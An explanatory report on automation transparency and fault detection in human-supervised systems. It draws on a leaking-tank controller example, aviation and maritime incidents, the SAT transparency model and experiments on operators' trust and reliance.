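# Automation transparency, operator trust and the responsibility for detecting faults

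## What do automation transparency and fault detection mean?

Automation transparency is the design principle that the displays for supervising an automatic system should show the person in charge what the system is doing and why. Fault detection is the job of noticing that something in the system has gone wrong. Both are relevant wherever a machine does most of the work and a person has to step in when it stops working properly, as in nuclear control rooms, aircraft cockpits, ships' bridges, trains and cars.

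### A leaking tank

In a factory, a pump fills a water tank, a pipe at the bottom feeds the rest of the plant, and a sensor measures the water level. A controller compares the reading with the level the plant needs (the set-point) and runs the pump faster when the water is low and slower when it is high. *Examples*, a chapter of a textbook on fault-tolerant control (Blanke, Kinnaert and colleagues, 2016), analyses a tank of this kind and then adds a leak.

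The level h changes with whatever flows in and out:

A · dh/dt = q_pump − q_out − q_leak

Here A is the area of the tank's floor and each q is a flow. A common type of controller, the proportional-integral or PI controller, sets the pump speed from the error e, which is the gap between the set-point and the reading:

pump speed = K_P · e + K_I · ∫ e dt

The constants K_P and K_I set how strongly the pump reacts. The integral term is the one that matters for the leak. It keeps growing while the water is below the set-point, so the pump speeds up until the error is back to zero, whatever caused it.

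In a hypothetical example, the plant draws 10 litres a minute and the pump can deliver at most 15. A crack opens and lets out 3 litres a minute. The level dips, the controller raises the pump to 13, and the level returns to the set-point. An operator who looks at the level sees a normal reading. When the crack widens and lets out 5 litres a minute, the pump runs at its maximum and the reading is still normal. The level starts to fall only when the crack widens further, and by then the controller can't raise the pump's output.

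Blanke and colleagues point out that the steady level is the same with or without the leak. The leak shows instead in the brief dip just after the crack opens and in the average flow from the pump, which rises from 10 to 13 litres a minute. The pump flow therefore showed evidence of the leak for hours while the operator was watching the level.

Control engineers count holding the level steady despite a leak as good behaviour. They call it "fault accommodation", and Blanke and colleagues list it among the problems a designer should solve. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes that would reveal it, until the trend is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements as well as correct them, and to "fail obviously". The two views are compatible, because the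 control action that maintains the water level also hides a sign of the leak.

### Faults, failures and what follows them

In this report, automation means a machine carrying out a function that a person once carried out or could carry out. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) quote a narrower definition from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), which covers only functions "previously carried out by a human". The wider definition also includes functions that a person could carry out but never has.

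The tank controller is component-level automation because it controls one local function. A program that takes a reactor through its whole start-up, opening valves and starting pumps in the right order, is agent automation because it coordinates many functions to reach a goal. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or takes over from either kind of automation while it runs, such as a pilot, driver, navigator or control-room worker.

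*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as a deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition. A fault may be in a sensor, a component or a program, and it can lead to a failure but is not itself a failure. The crack in the tank is a fault, but there is no failure until the level falls, because the controller is still doing its job while the pump keeps up.

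In this report, "failure" means that the automation no longer does what it is meant to do, either because of a fault or because it is outside the conditions it was designed for. IFAC uses the term more narrowly, for a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function under specified operating conditions. That would exclude a case where the tank is sound but the plant suddenly draws 20 litres a minute. Every part works as built, but the level still falls because the controller's designer did not plan for those conditions. The broader definition includes this case because the operator faces the same problem as with a fault.

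A silent failure is one that the system does not announce. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe the well-known case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's navigation system lost its satellite signal and fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on its intended course and did not indicate how good the position data were. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours while the error accumulated, and discovered the error only when the ship ran aground.

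A fault calls for detection, diagnosis and response, which people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech. Detection means establishing that something is wrong. Diagnosis means establishing what is wrong, where and how badly, for example that water is leaking from a crack in the tank rather than a valve stuck open downstream, and that the leak is 3 litres a minute. Response is what a person or machine then does about the fault, such as pumping harder, switching to a spare pipe or shutting the plant down. Engineers call the response a fallback when it has to bring the system to a safe state after a failure.

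Different parties can do these jobs. An alarm might detect the leak, a technician diagnose it and the operator stop the pump. Response can also happen without detection. In the tank example, the controller responds rather well to the leak, though no person or device has detected it.

### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call them "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy.

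Seeing-into transparency lets the operator observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe it more simply as conveying what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, generally use "transparency" in this sense.

Seeing-through transparency means that the operator does not notice the automation. The usual example is a remote-controlled robot arm. If the video is sharp and the delay is short, the operator feels as if they were handling the object directly. Designers of computer networks and mobile phone systems also use "transparent" in this sense.

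For the tank, a seeing-into display would show the pump's speed, with its normal range and maximum, beside the water level. A seeing-through design would show the operator only a tank that stays full. Both could truthfully be called transparent, so Skraaning and colleagues prefer the term "apparency" for the seeing-into kind. In this report, "transparency" has only the seeing-into sense, and "hidden automation" means automation designed to work unnoticed in the background. Designers may deliberately hide automation, because a function that never needs attention leaves the operator free to attend to those that do.

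Transparency in this sense is a property of the interface. A manual that explains PI controllers may be useful, but it does not show anyone that the pump is at 13.

### Levels and stages

How much there is to see depends on how much the machine does. The oldest scale still in common use comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of undersea vehicles that people steer from a distance to search for objects and recover them. It has ten levels, given here in the form that later writers usually cite:

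| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
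| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part left to the person |

The scale combines how much the person decides with how much the person is told. Up to level 7, the person's share of the decision-making shrinks. From level 7 to level 9, the machine does the same work, but less information reaches the person. For example, a tank controller whose pump speed appears on a second screen when someone calls it up is at about level 8. Removing that screen would move the controller up the scale, even though it would control nothing more.

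A single number also does not show which part of a task the machine has taken over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A system that highlights targets on a screen automates part of the first stage, and one that critiques the operator's diagnosis belongs to the second. They also stressed that automation changes the work people do and does not merely replace it.

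The tank controller covers all four stages for the water level. It reads the sensor, compares the reading with the set-point, calculates a pump speed and drives the pump. It covers none of these stages for the leak unless someone has added a check on the pump. A system can be fully automatic in its task but not at all automatic in dealing with its own faults, and neither scale shows this difference.

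More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models of types and levels of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The scales are still a convenient way to describe who does what, and industries have made their own, such as the SAE J3016 driving levels for road vehicles. But it would be a mistake to derive predictions about people directly from them.

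### Trust, reliance and situation awareness

Lee and Seppelt describe trust as the attitude that automation will help an operator achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as whether they accept the automation's advice and whether they leave it running or take over. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but other factors also matter. Lee and Seppelt report that reliance on a route-planning aid depended on the difference between operators' trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability. A person with modest trust in a machine may therefore still rely on it heavily if they have even less confidence in their own ability.

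Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways in which reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying too much, which leads people to monitor badly or to accept poor decisions. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* are a standard example. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, and its common cause is false alarms. The arithmetic behind this is unforgiving when the fault is rare. Imagine a leak alarm that never misses a leak and goes off wrongly on only one day in a hundred. If leaks happen once in a thousand days, the operator will hear about ten false alarms for each real one, and it is easy to see why they might switch it off. (Parasuraman and Riley have a third term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate functions without regard to the effect on the people left to work with them.)

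Disuse of automation does not always come from distrust. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on their own skill. Someone who saw only that the switch was set to manual could easily have attributed it to a lack of trust. Measures of trust and reliance can diverge in experiments for similar reasons. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the automation performs in the situation at hand, which is a harder goal than trust alone.

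Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A tank operator with good situation awareness notices that the pump is at 13, realises that water must be escaping somewhere, and expects trouble when the pump reaches 15. An operator who sees only the water level cannot work out that water is escaping or anticipate the trouble.

### The two claims

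The first claim is that transparency leads to understanding, correct use and trust. Skraaning and colleagues describe part of this claim as a tenet of safe operation, that automation should behave in ways operators can understand and predict so that they can rely on it appropriately. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that an operator who can see into the automation should be better able to perceive, understand and predict its performance, and so to decide whether to use it.

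Each of these steps depends on the one before, and any of them can fail. The operator may see that the pump is at 13 but not know that 10 is normal, or may understand the problem but be too busy to act. Trust is the step least closely tied to transparency. Skraaning and colleagues warn against presuming that transparency arose as an answer to the problem of trust, since trust has many sources unrelated to disclosure. For example, most people will trust a tank controller after ten years without a leak, even if they have never looked into how it works.

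The second claim is that at every level of automation, someone or something must be assigned to detect faults. It comes partly from Bainbridge, who argued that people cannot keep watching for rare events, so an alarm system has to do it, and then asked who notices when the alarm system is not working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a similar position for its own industry. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, calls it essential that plant personnel can detect the failure of a digital system and switch to backups. By "degraded" the NRC means anything from a minor loss of function to complete failure, and it notes that deteriorating sensors can mislead operators about the state of the plant. The claim examined here is wider than the NRC's in that it allows the detector to be a machine.

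Neither claim implies the other. A display of pump speed makes the controller transparent, but the leak still goes unfound if nobody is responsible for watching the display. A hidden circuit that compares the pump's flow with its usual value and sounds a horn would find the leak even though the operator saw nothing of the controller. Whether the horn could replace the display depends on how often such circuits themselves miss faults, and on what an operator who has seen nothing until then can do once it sounds.

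## How is seeing into automation supposed to help its operator?

Transparency is supposed to lead to correct use in five steps, each depending on the one before. The interface displays information about the automation, and the operator notices it, understands what the automation is doing, predicts what it will do next, and so leaves it running when it is right and steps in when it is wrong.

The chance of failure grows with each link in such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds 90% of the time when the earlier links have held. The whole chain then holds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A perfect display would raise that only to about 66%, because the other four links could still fail.

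### Feedback and "overautomation"

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the psychologist Norman (1989) disagreed with the many people in the 1980s who blamed accidents in modern aircraft and plants on too much automation. One of his cases is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The loss would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it until it reached the limit of its control. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. The autopilot had hidden the engine trouble just as the tank controller hid the leak.

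Norman then imagined that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, the flight would be just as automatic, since someone else would be flying. But a first officer who had to keep correcting more and more would probably mention it and ask why, and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier. Norman concluded that the problem was the lack of continual feedback, not automation itself.

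Norman backed this up with the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft that came in too low at Cape Cod. Automation played no part in it. The captain, who may already have been dead from a heart attack, had not answered the first officer's callouts, but he hardly ever answered them, so his silence didn't signal that anything was wrong. The case shows that feedback can be missing without any automation. It also weakens the comparison with a human crew, because people don't reliably keep each other informed either. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the "ground".

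Automation can also remove feedback that nobody designed. Norman mentions paper mills where operators once walked the floor, smelling, hearing and feeling the process, and later sat above it in a soundproof glass control room with meters that did not give them the same information. Designers tend to overlook such losses because the automation works without the feedback. An autopilot, for example, holds the wings level whether or not anyone can see how hard it is working.

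Norman proposed making automation either simpler or much more capable. He thought the automation of his day could take over routine work but could not handle every abnormality or report its own difficulties. In a later essay, he recalled arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because its supervisors learn to be complacent.

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, reached a similar conclusion by starting from the pilot's responsibility. US aviation rules make the pilot in command answerable for the safety of the flight, and Billings worked out what a pilot needs to bear that responsibility. He argued that pilots must play an active part in a flight to command it, and that they need information about its state and progress to do so. They must also be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail in unpredicted ways. Monitoring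 works only if the automation normally behaves predictably, since otherwise the pilot has no expectation to compare its behaviour with. Billings wanted the automation to monitor the pilot as well, and he thought that each needed information about what the other was trying to do.

By Norman's argument, there would be little reason to provide feedback if it did not help crews. Billings's argument would still partly hold, because it would seem wrong to make pilots responsible for a machine whose workings they cannot see. One could reply that someone else should then be responsible, but Billings treated the pilot's authority as an axiom.

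### Getting the operator to notice

A designer has to choose what to display before anyone knows what will go wrong. Norman thought that any competent programmer could write a monitor for an autopilot that is correcting too hard, or for a tank that is losing fuel when it shouldn't. But the next problem will involve another system and a slightly different anomaly, and in 1989 nobody knew how to monitor for anomalies in general. The information on the display must also be true. If a faulty sensor makes the automation's information wrong, a display that reproduces it accurately will give the operator the same wrong information.

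People can miss true and relevant information even when it is in plain sight. Norman describes a report from the captain of a three-engine airliner. Soon after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that one fuel tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing from another. While the second officer went to look at the wing from a cabin window, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been turning the wheel to keep the aircraft level as the weight shifted. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

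The wheel was in front of all three crew members, and its position showed how hard the autopilot was working. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer in that trial had read the accident report beforehand and still failed to notice the wheel. This was only one trial, but it makes carelessness a less convincing explanation.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, distinguish the availability of data, which means only that the data are present somewhere in some form, from observability, which concerns the mental work needed to interpret them. The control wheel's position was available but poorly observable, because a crew member had to look at it, remember its usual position and know why a slow change mattered. Woods and Sarter's demanding test of a display is whether it helps people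 notice things they were not looking for or expecting.

In the cockpits studied, changes in the autopilot's mode were easy to miss. Small text labels on the main flight display showed the current mode, and one pilot said that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare at it". Crews mostly found out that they had misunderstood the automation when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. This can leave too little time to recover.

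Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, looked at cars that steer themselves while the driver supervises. In two of the models, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the system was on but not working properly. Unless a sound accompanies the change, a driver who is watching the road, as instructed, will see it only by chance. Without a warning, drivers are also likely to assume that a system they have switched on is working.

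Woods and Sarter want feedback that builds up in stages as the automation approaches the limit of what it can do. For the leaking tank, that might mean a pump reading that changes colour at 12 litres a minute, with a sound at 14. Most alarms go off at a fixed threshold, which Woods and Sarter say is often too early or too late. Norman gives the overuse of alarms as a good example of how not to inform people. A sound that played whenever the autopilot adjusted the aircraft's trim, for instance, would go off constantly in normal flight.

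They also want displays to emphasise changes, show what should happen next, and let a pilot spot anything abnormal at a glance. Their model is the moving map, which shows the aircraft's position and its route ahead in one picture. A similar display for climbs and descents is much harder to design because it has to represent three dimensions and time. When something is going wrong, the crew most needs the display but also has more demands on its attention, so a display that takes effort to read is least useful then.

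### Understanding, predicting and stepping in

An operator who notices a change also has to understand what it means. Woods and Sarter describe "automation surprises", in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The crew's questions include what it is doing, why it did that, and how it got into this mode. These surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

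A display addresses the weak feedback and may help with the gaps in pilots' knowledge, but training matters too. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the systems took more time to learn than the airlines had available. Some taught a set of "basic" modes and left pilots to learn the rest while flying passengers. A pilot who has never learned a mode may read its label correctly without knowing what the mode does. In a later book, Billings associated the main problems of aviation automation with its complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity, and a better display reduces the opacity without making the automation simpler.

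A person can understand what a machine is doing now and still be wrong about what it will do next. The autopilots that Woods and Sarter studied could change mode on their own, depending on their internal logic and outside conditions, but the displays mostly showed only the current set-up. To predict a change, the pilot had to know the rule that triggered it and remember to check whether its conditions were close to being met. Designers can display the coming change, or they can remove some of the modes, which makes the automation more predictable without adding anything to the screen. Neither will help much in conditions that nobody planned for.

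Finally, the operator has to use the prediction correctly. An operator who knows that the automation is about to turn left still needs some independent way to tell whether left is wrong, such as a view out of the window, a second instrument or experience of similar situations. Without one, the operator may find a clear explanation of a bad decision as convincing as a clear explanation of a good one.

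Operators can also judge the automation correctly and still not act on that judgment. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See) notes that operators who trust a machine and intend to use it may lack the time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Operators face similar obstacles when they need to step in. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on human oversight, cites a finding that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over a car. The review adds that an overseer needs enough knowledge to understand the system and the power to intervene in it.

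In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) pair observability with directability, meaning that people can redirect the machine smoothly when they see a need. On many systems, people can intervene only by switching the automation off. Woods and Sarter consider this a poor arrangement because either the machine does the whole job without using what the person knows, or the person takes over the whole job without the machine's help while the situation is getting worse. Bainbridge observed that the person's manual skills may also have faded from lack of use. An operator who sees a problem coming but has only an off switch might reasonably hesitate to use it.

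### What designers should show

Lee and See sort the information that supports appropriate trust into purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built the automation for. Process is how it works, including whether its method suits the situation. Performance is how well it is doing now and has done in the past. Operators can need each kind of information at several levels of detail, from the whole system down to a single mode. For example, a pilot may have good reason to trust an autopilot in level flight but not in a particular landing mode.

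The psychologist Jessie Chen and colleagues built on these categories in the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which they developed for military operators who work with intelligent software agents. Its three levels correspond to the perceiving, understanding and anticipating that make up situation awareness. At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 adds the agent's reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcome the agent projects and how uncertain that outcome is.

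A hypothetical ship is heading due north at 12 knots. Another ship, about 6 nautical miles away, ahead and to the right, is heading west at the same speed. The first ship's collision-avoidance system plans a turn.

| SAT level | What the navigator sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Turn 30° to the right in 4 minutes; keep the speed at 12 knots |
| 2. Reasons | On the present course the ships will pass 0.2 miles apart; the other ship is crossing from the right, so this ship must give way; the turn is large enough for the other crew to notice |
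| 3. Projection and uncertainty | This ship will pass behind the other, 1.4 miles away at the closest point, in 17 minutes; if the other ship slows to 8 knots when this one turns, 0.9 miles; if it turns 45° to its left instead, 0.4 miles |

A navigator who sees only the plan won't be surprised by the turn but cannot judge whether it is a good one. The reasons give the navigator something to check. If they mention only one ship and the navigator can also see a fishing boat close by on the right, the system has planned the turn without accounting for the boat. The projection shows the navigator what to watch. A left turn by the other ship would cut the distance from 1.4 miles to 0.4, so the navigator should watch its heading and decide beforehand when to intervene. Without the two less favourable figures, 1.4 miles could easily seem certain.

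The navigator found the fishing boat by looking out of the window, though, not on the display. Carsten and Martens make a related point about a Tesla display that drew the surrounding vehicles and lane markings in detail. A driver can see what the car has detected, but has to compare the picture with the road to work out what it has missed. The display also keeps the driver's eyes off the road for longer. Carsten and Martens judged it better suited to building trust than to keeping drivers ready to intervene. Similarly, the SAT levels specify what information to show, but not how to get a busy navigator to notice it.

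Joseph Lyons's 2013 model of human-robot interaction includes information flowing in both directions. The robot should convey its purpose, its current task and progress, how it reaches decisions, and the conditions around it. It should also convey what it has registered about the person, such as how the two are dividing the work and whether the person seems tired or overloaded. On a ship, this might mean an on-screen message that the system is leaving the next turn to the navigator. If the navigator thinks the system will make that turn, the message could prevent an accident that a perfect account of the system's reasoning would not.

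Matthew Johnson and colleagues, including Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, set out coactive design, an approach for robots that work with people as interdependent teammates. It requires observability, predictability and directability. A display alone can't provide all three, because predictability depends partly on how the robot behaves and directability depends on its controls. A directable ship system would let the navigator ask for an earlier or wider turn while the system kept running, and would then show the new projection.

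In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) drew up guidelines for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who review control room designs. The topics include displays, controls, modes, levels of automation and the handling of failures. Under these guidelines, operators should be able to follow the automation's goals, status, progress, reasoning and difficulties, see who is responsible for what, and redirect the automation or take over from it. Messages from the automation should be graded by importance so that they don't intrude too much.

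One of the guidelines also uses the example of a leaking tank. When the automation can no longer hold the level, the operators need to find out quickly whether the fault is in the automation or in the tank. O'Hara and colleagues therefore want a display that shows both the automation and the parts of the plant it acts on. A screen showing only the controller's logic, which many people would consider transparent, would not help much here because the controller is working as designed.

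O'Hara and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence. Many of the studies they drew on had students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop computers, which differs greatly from the work of trained crews in a control room. They found much less research on the design of interfaces to automation than on trust or levels of automation, and most of the interface research dealt with very general features.

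### Has anyone tested the SAT model properly?

Skraaning and colleagues call SAT the most ambitious formulation of seeing-into transparency, and they reviewed the attempts to test it. They distinguish verification, which means checking whether the displays in the experiments followed the model, from validation, which means checking whether the model correctly predicts how the displays affect the people who use them.

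On verification, they found that researchers had built SAT differently across experiments. Some designs placed content that the model assigns to one level at another level, or at two levels at once. Designs also differed from each other, even when they came from the laboratory that had developed the model. Bhaskara and colleagues, who also reviewed this research, noticed the inconsistencies independently.

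One researcher might put the ship's 0.2-mile passing distance at level 2, as a reason for the turn, while another might put it at level 3, as a projection. Both choices are defensible. But if navigators then do better with level 3 in only one of the two studies, it is hard to tell whether the studies conflict on the value of projections or the researchers labelled the same information differently.

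The results on validation were mixed. Skraaning and colleagues found the strongest support for improvements in task performance and trust, but even these results were inconsistent. Effects on workload appeared in only some of the data, and effects on situation awareness were few and weak, which is awkward for a model that takes its name and structure from situation awareness. The researchers recommended adding a control condition without transparency to test the model's predictions more thoroughly, and concluded that it would be premature to accept SAT as either verified or validated.

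This doesn't refute SAT, because a failed prediction is only weak evidence against a model when it is unclear whether the display followed it, and a successful one is equally weak evidence in its favour. A designer can still use the three levels as a checklist of things to consider, but has no good reason to expect a particular gain from moving up a level.

### Glass, translucent and black boxes

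SAT and Lyons's model both aim for automation that the operator can see into fully. Skraaning and colleagues class them, along with coactive design, as "glass box" approaches. The opposite extreme is the "black box", where the operator sees only the inputs and outputs. Between the two they add a "translucent box", which gives useful but limited insight.

Each type gives the operator a different level of understanding. With a glass box, the operator understands in depth how the automation works. With a translucent box, the operator gets a simplified rationale, which is enough to justify trusting a decision without following how the system reached it. With a black box, the designer assumes the operator doesn't need to understand the automation. On the ship, a glass box might show every course the system considered and how it scored them. A translucent box might show only "giving way to the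 ship on the right" and the new track on the chart, while a black box would turn the ship without an explanation.

The black-box category covers two kinds of automation. Some methods, such as deep learning, are opaque because people cannot easily follow them. Engineers understand others well but deliberately hide their workings from the operator, as with the computers that translate a pilot's movements into movements of the control surfaces. A designer who decides that the pilot needs more information can accurately explain what these computers do, but may be able to offer only an approximate explanation of a deep learning system.

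Skraaning and colleagues could not find any existing method for designing translucency, although it sounds like a sensible compromise. They suggest borrowing from relationships in which one party only partly understands the other, such as a rider and a horse. A rider knows a good deal about when the horse will refuse a fence and almost nothing about its nervous system. But riders learn this over years with an animal that stays much the same, whereas automation may be redesigned while its operators are still learning it.

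### Transparent to whom?

People other than operators also need to see into automation. In 2021 the engineering association IEEE approved a transparency standard for autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, known in draft as P7001. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, explained the idea in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017). He argues that users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public each need a different kind of transparency.

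In Winfield's example, an elderly person should be able to ask her care robot why it just did something and get an answer she can understand. A certifier needs technical details and verified test results. An investigator needs a log of what happened before and during an accident, and Winfield thinks it should be illegal to operate such a system without a recorder. Lawyers and expert witnesses need transparency to inform the evidence they give, and the public needs an accessible explanation of what the robot is and how it works. The working group aimed to set measurable levels of transparency for each of these groups, so that an assessor could test a system against them.

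A system can therefore serve one group well and another badly. If the ship's collision-avoidance system keeps a complete log but shows the navigator nothing, an investigator has time to read the whole log months later and reconstruct the planned turn, but the navigator has only four minutes. A certifier can examine the method for choosing turns before the ship sails and may find errors that no navigator could spot from the bridge, but will not be there when the sensors miss a fishing boat.

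## Do operators perform better when automation is transparent?

Operators often perform better when automation is transparent, but not consistently enough for designers to count on an improvement. Researchers usually test this by giving people the same task with displays that show different amounts of information about the automation. They then compare how well people perform, how much they know about the situation and how hard they have to work.

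### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant it controls. In the first two experiments, the automation worked on single components and consisted of controllers, protections, short automatic programs and interlocks, which block unsafe actions such as starting a pump against a closed valve.

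The transparent interface, as van de Merwe and colleagues describe it in their review, showed automatic activity beside the component it affected, had screens for following individual controllers and programs in detail, and gave crews messages about what the automation was doing. Crews using it responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more deviations in the process and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated their task as less complex.

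The effect on situation awareness depended on the messages' content. In the first experiment, the messages identified only the equipment that had failed, and the crews rated their awareness no higher than with the traditional interface. In the second, some messages also explained why it had failed, and the ratings rose. Van de Merwe and colleagues are wary of such ratings because people who rate their own awareness may be reporting their confidence in it. In another experiment in the review, greater transparency improved people's scores on a test of their knowledge of the situation but not their self-ratings. The nuclear crews' faster responses are therefore better evidence than their ratings.

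In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the plant's cold start-up procedure while the crew monitored it and stepped in when something interrupted it. In the transparent condition, two extra displays showed the agent's current step, its alerts, and its past and upcoming actions. Without these displays, the crew had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. The displays made no difference to the crews' workload, their awareness, their ratings of their own performance or how many goals they achieved, but crews who had them noticed fewer process deviations and checked plant information less often.

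Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews lacked the capacity to watch the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the new displays drew their attention. For example, if a tank starts to leak while the agent is on step 14 of 30, the agent's display correctly shows step 14, but a crew member reading it is not looking at the tank. In the first two experiments, much of the information about the automation was next to the component, so an operator could see both at a glance. But those experiments also had some separate screens, so separation may not be the whole explanation.

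The crew's job had also changed. Operators who are running a plant can use information about a controller in their next action, but operators who are watching an agent may have no immediate use for what they read. The third experiment differed from the other two in the automation, the crew's job and the layout of the displays, and any of these could have caused the different result. Putting the agent's activity on the plant displays that crews already use could help separate these causes. Skraaning and Jamieson reasonably advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents, but their result doesn't rule out that crews could benefit from a transparent agent with a better display.

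### Accepting and rejecting advice

An operator who only has to accept or reject a machine's advice has a much simpler job, and researchers can score every decision as right or wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 undergraduates 200 simulated missions each. In each mission, the student had 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, how much each of these counted in that mission, and conditions such as rain along the route. A decision aid called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

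For half of the missions, the display showed only how heavily the Recommender had weighted travel time, fuel and discovery. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each of the three, with bar graphs showing how it had calculated the scores. When the Recommender was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. The more transparent display made these mistakes visible. If the Recommender had left out rain on the route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the bar graph.

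These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no further information:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

With the Recommender right in 75 missions out of 100, these rates work out at about 82 correct choices with low transparency and between 86 and 87 with high transparency. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting good advice. The students still followed about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations, even though the evidence against them was now on the screen. (In their practice missions, without the Recommender, the same students had chosen correctly 84% of the time. The less transparent version of the aid may therefore have been of little use to them.)

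Tatasciore and colleagues separate two things that can change in a task like this. One is sensitivity, or how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, and the other is bias, or how inclined they are to agree whatever the advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts a share into a distance from 50% on the normal curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a stronger lean towards agreeing. With high transparency, average d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18 and average c moved from −0.23 to −0.40.

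The students had therefore become both better at judging the advice and more inclined to accept it. For wrong advice, the two changes almost cancelled out, so the students rejected it about as often as before. Judging from the group's acceptance rates, if their sensitivity had improved by the same amount but their bias had not changed, they would have accepted about 89% of correct advice and rejected about 77% of wrong advice. That could easily be the better outcome for a system where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

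Tatasciore and colleagues think people may not always examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice. The layout may have contributed, because the more transparent display put a green border around the bar of the vehicle that the Recommender rated better. A student in a hurry could look for the green borders without comparing the graph with the map. The faster decisions are consistent with this, but the graphs could also have sped up decisions by saving mental arithmetic.

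The other 67 students also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had learned meant 60% or 90%. This made no overall difference to their accuracy. They did respond to the information, but they rejected less of the Recommender's wrong advice when it was highly confident (64%) than when it was somewhat confident (74%). In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg likewise found no benefit from confidence estimates in a ship-collision task.

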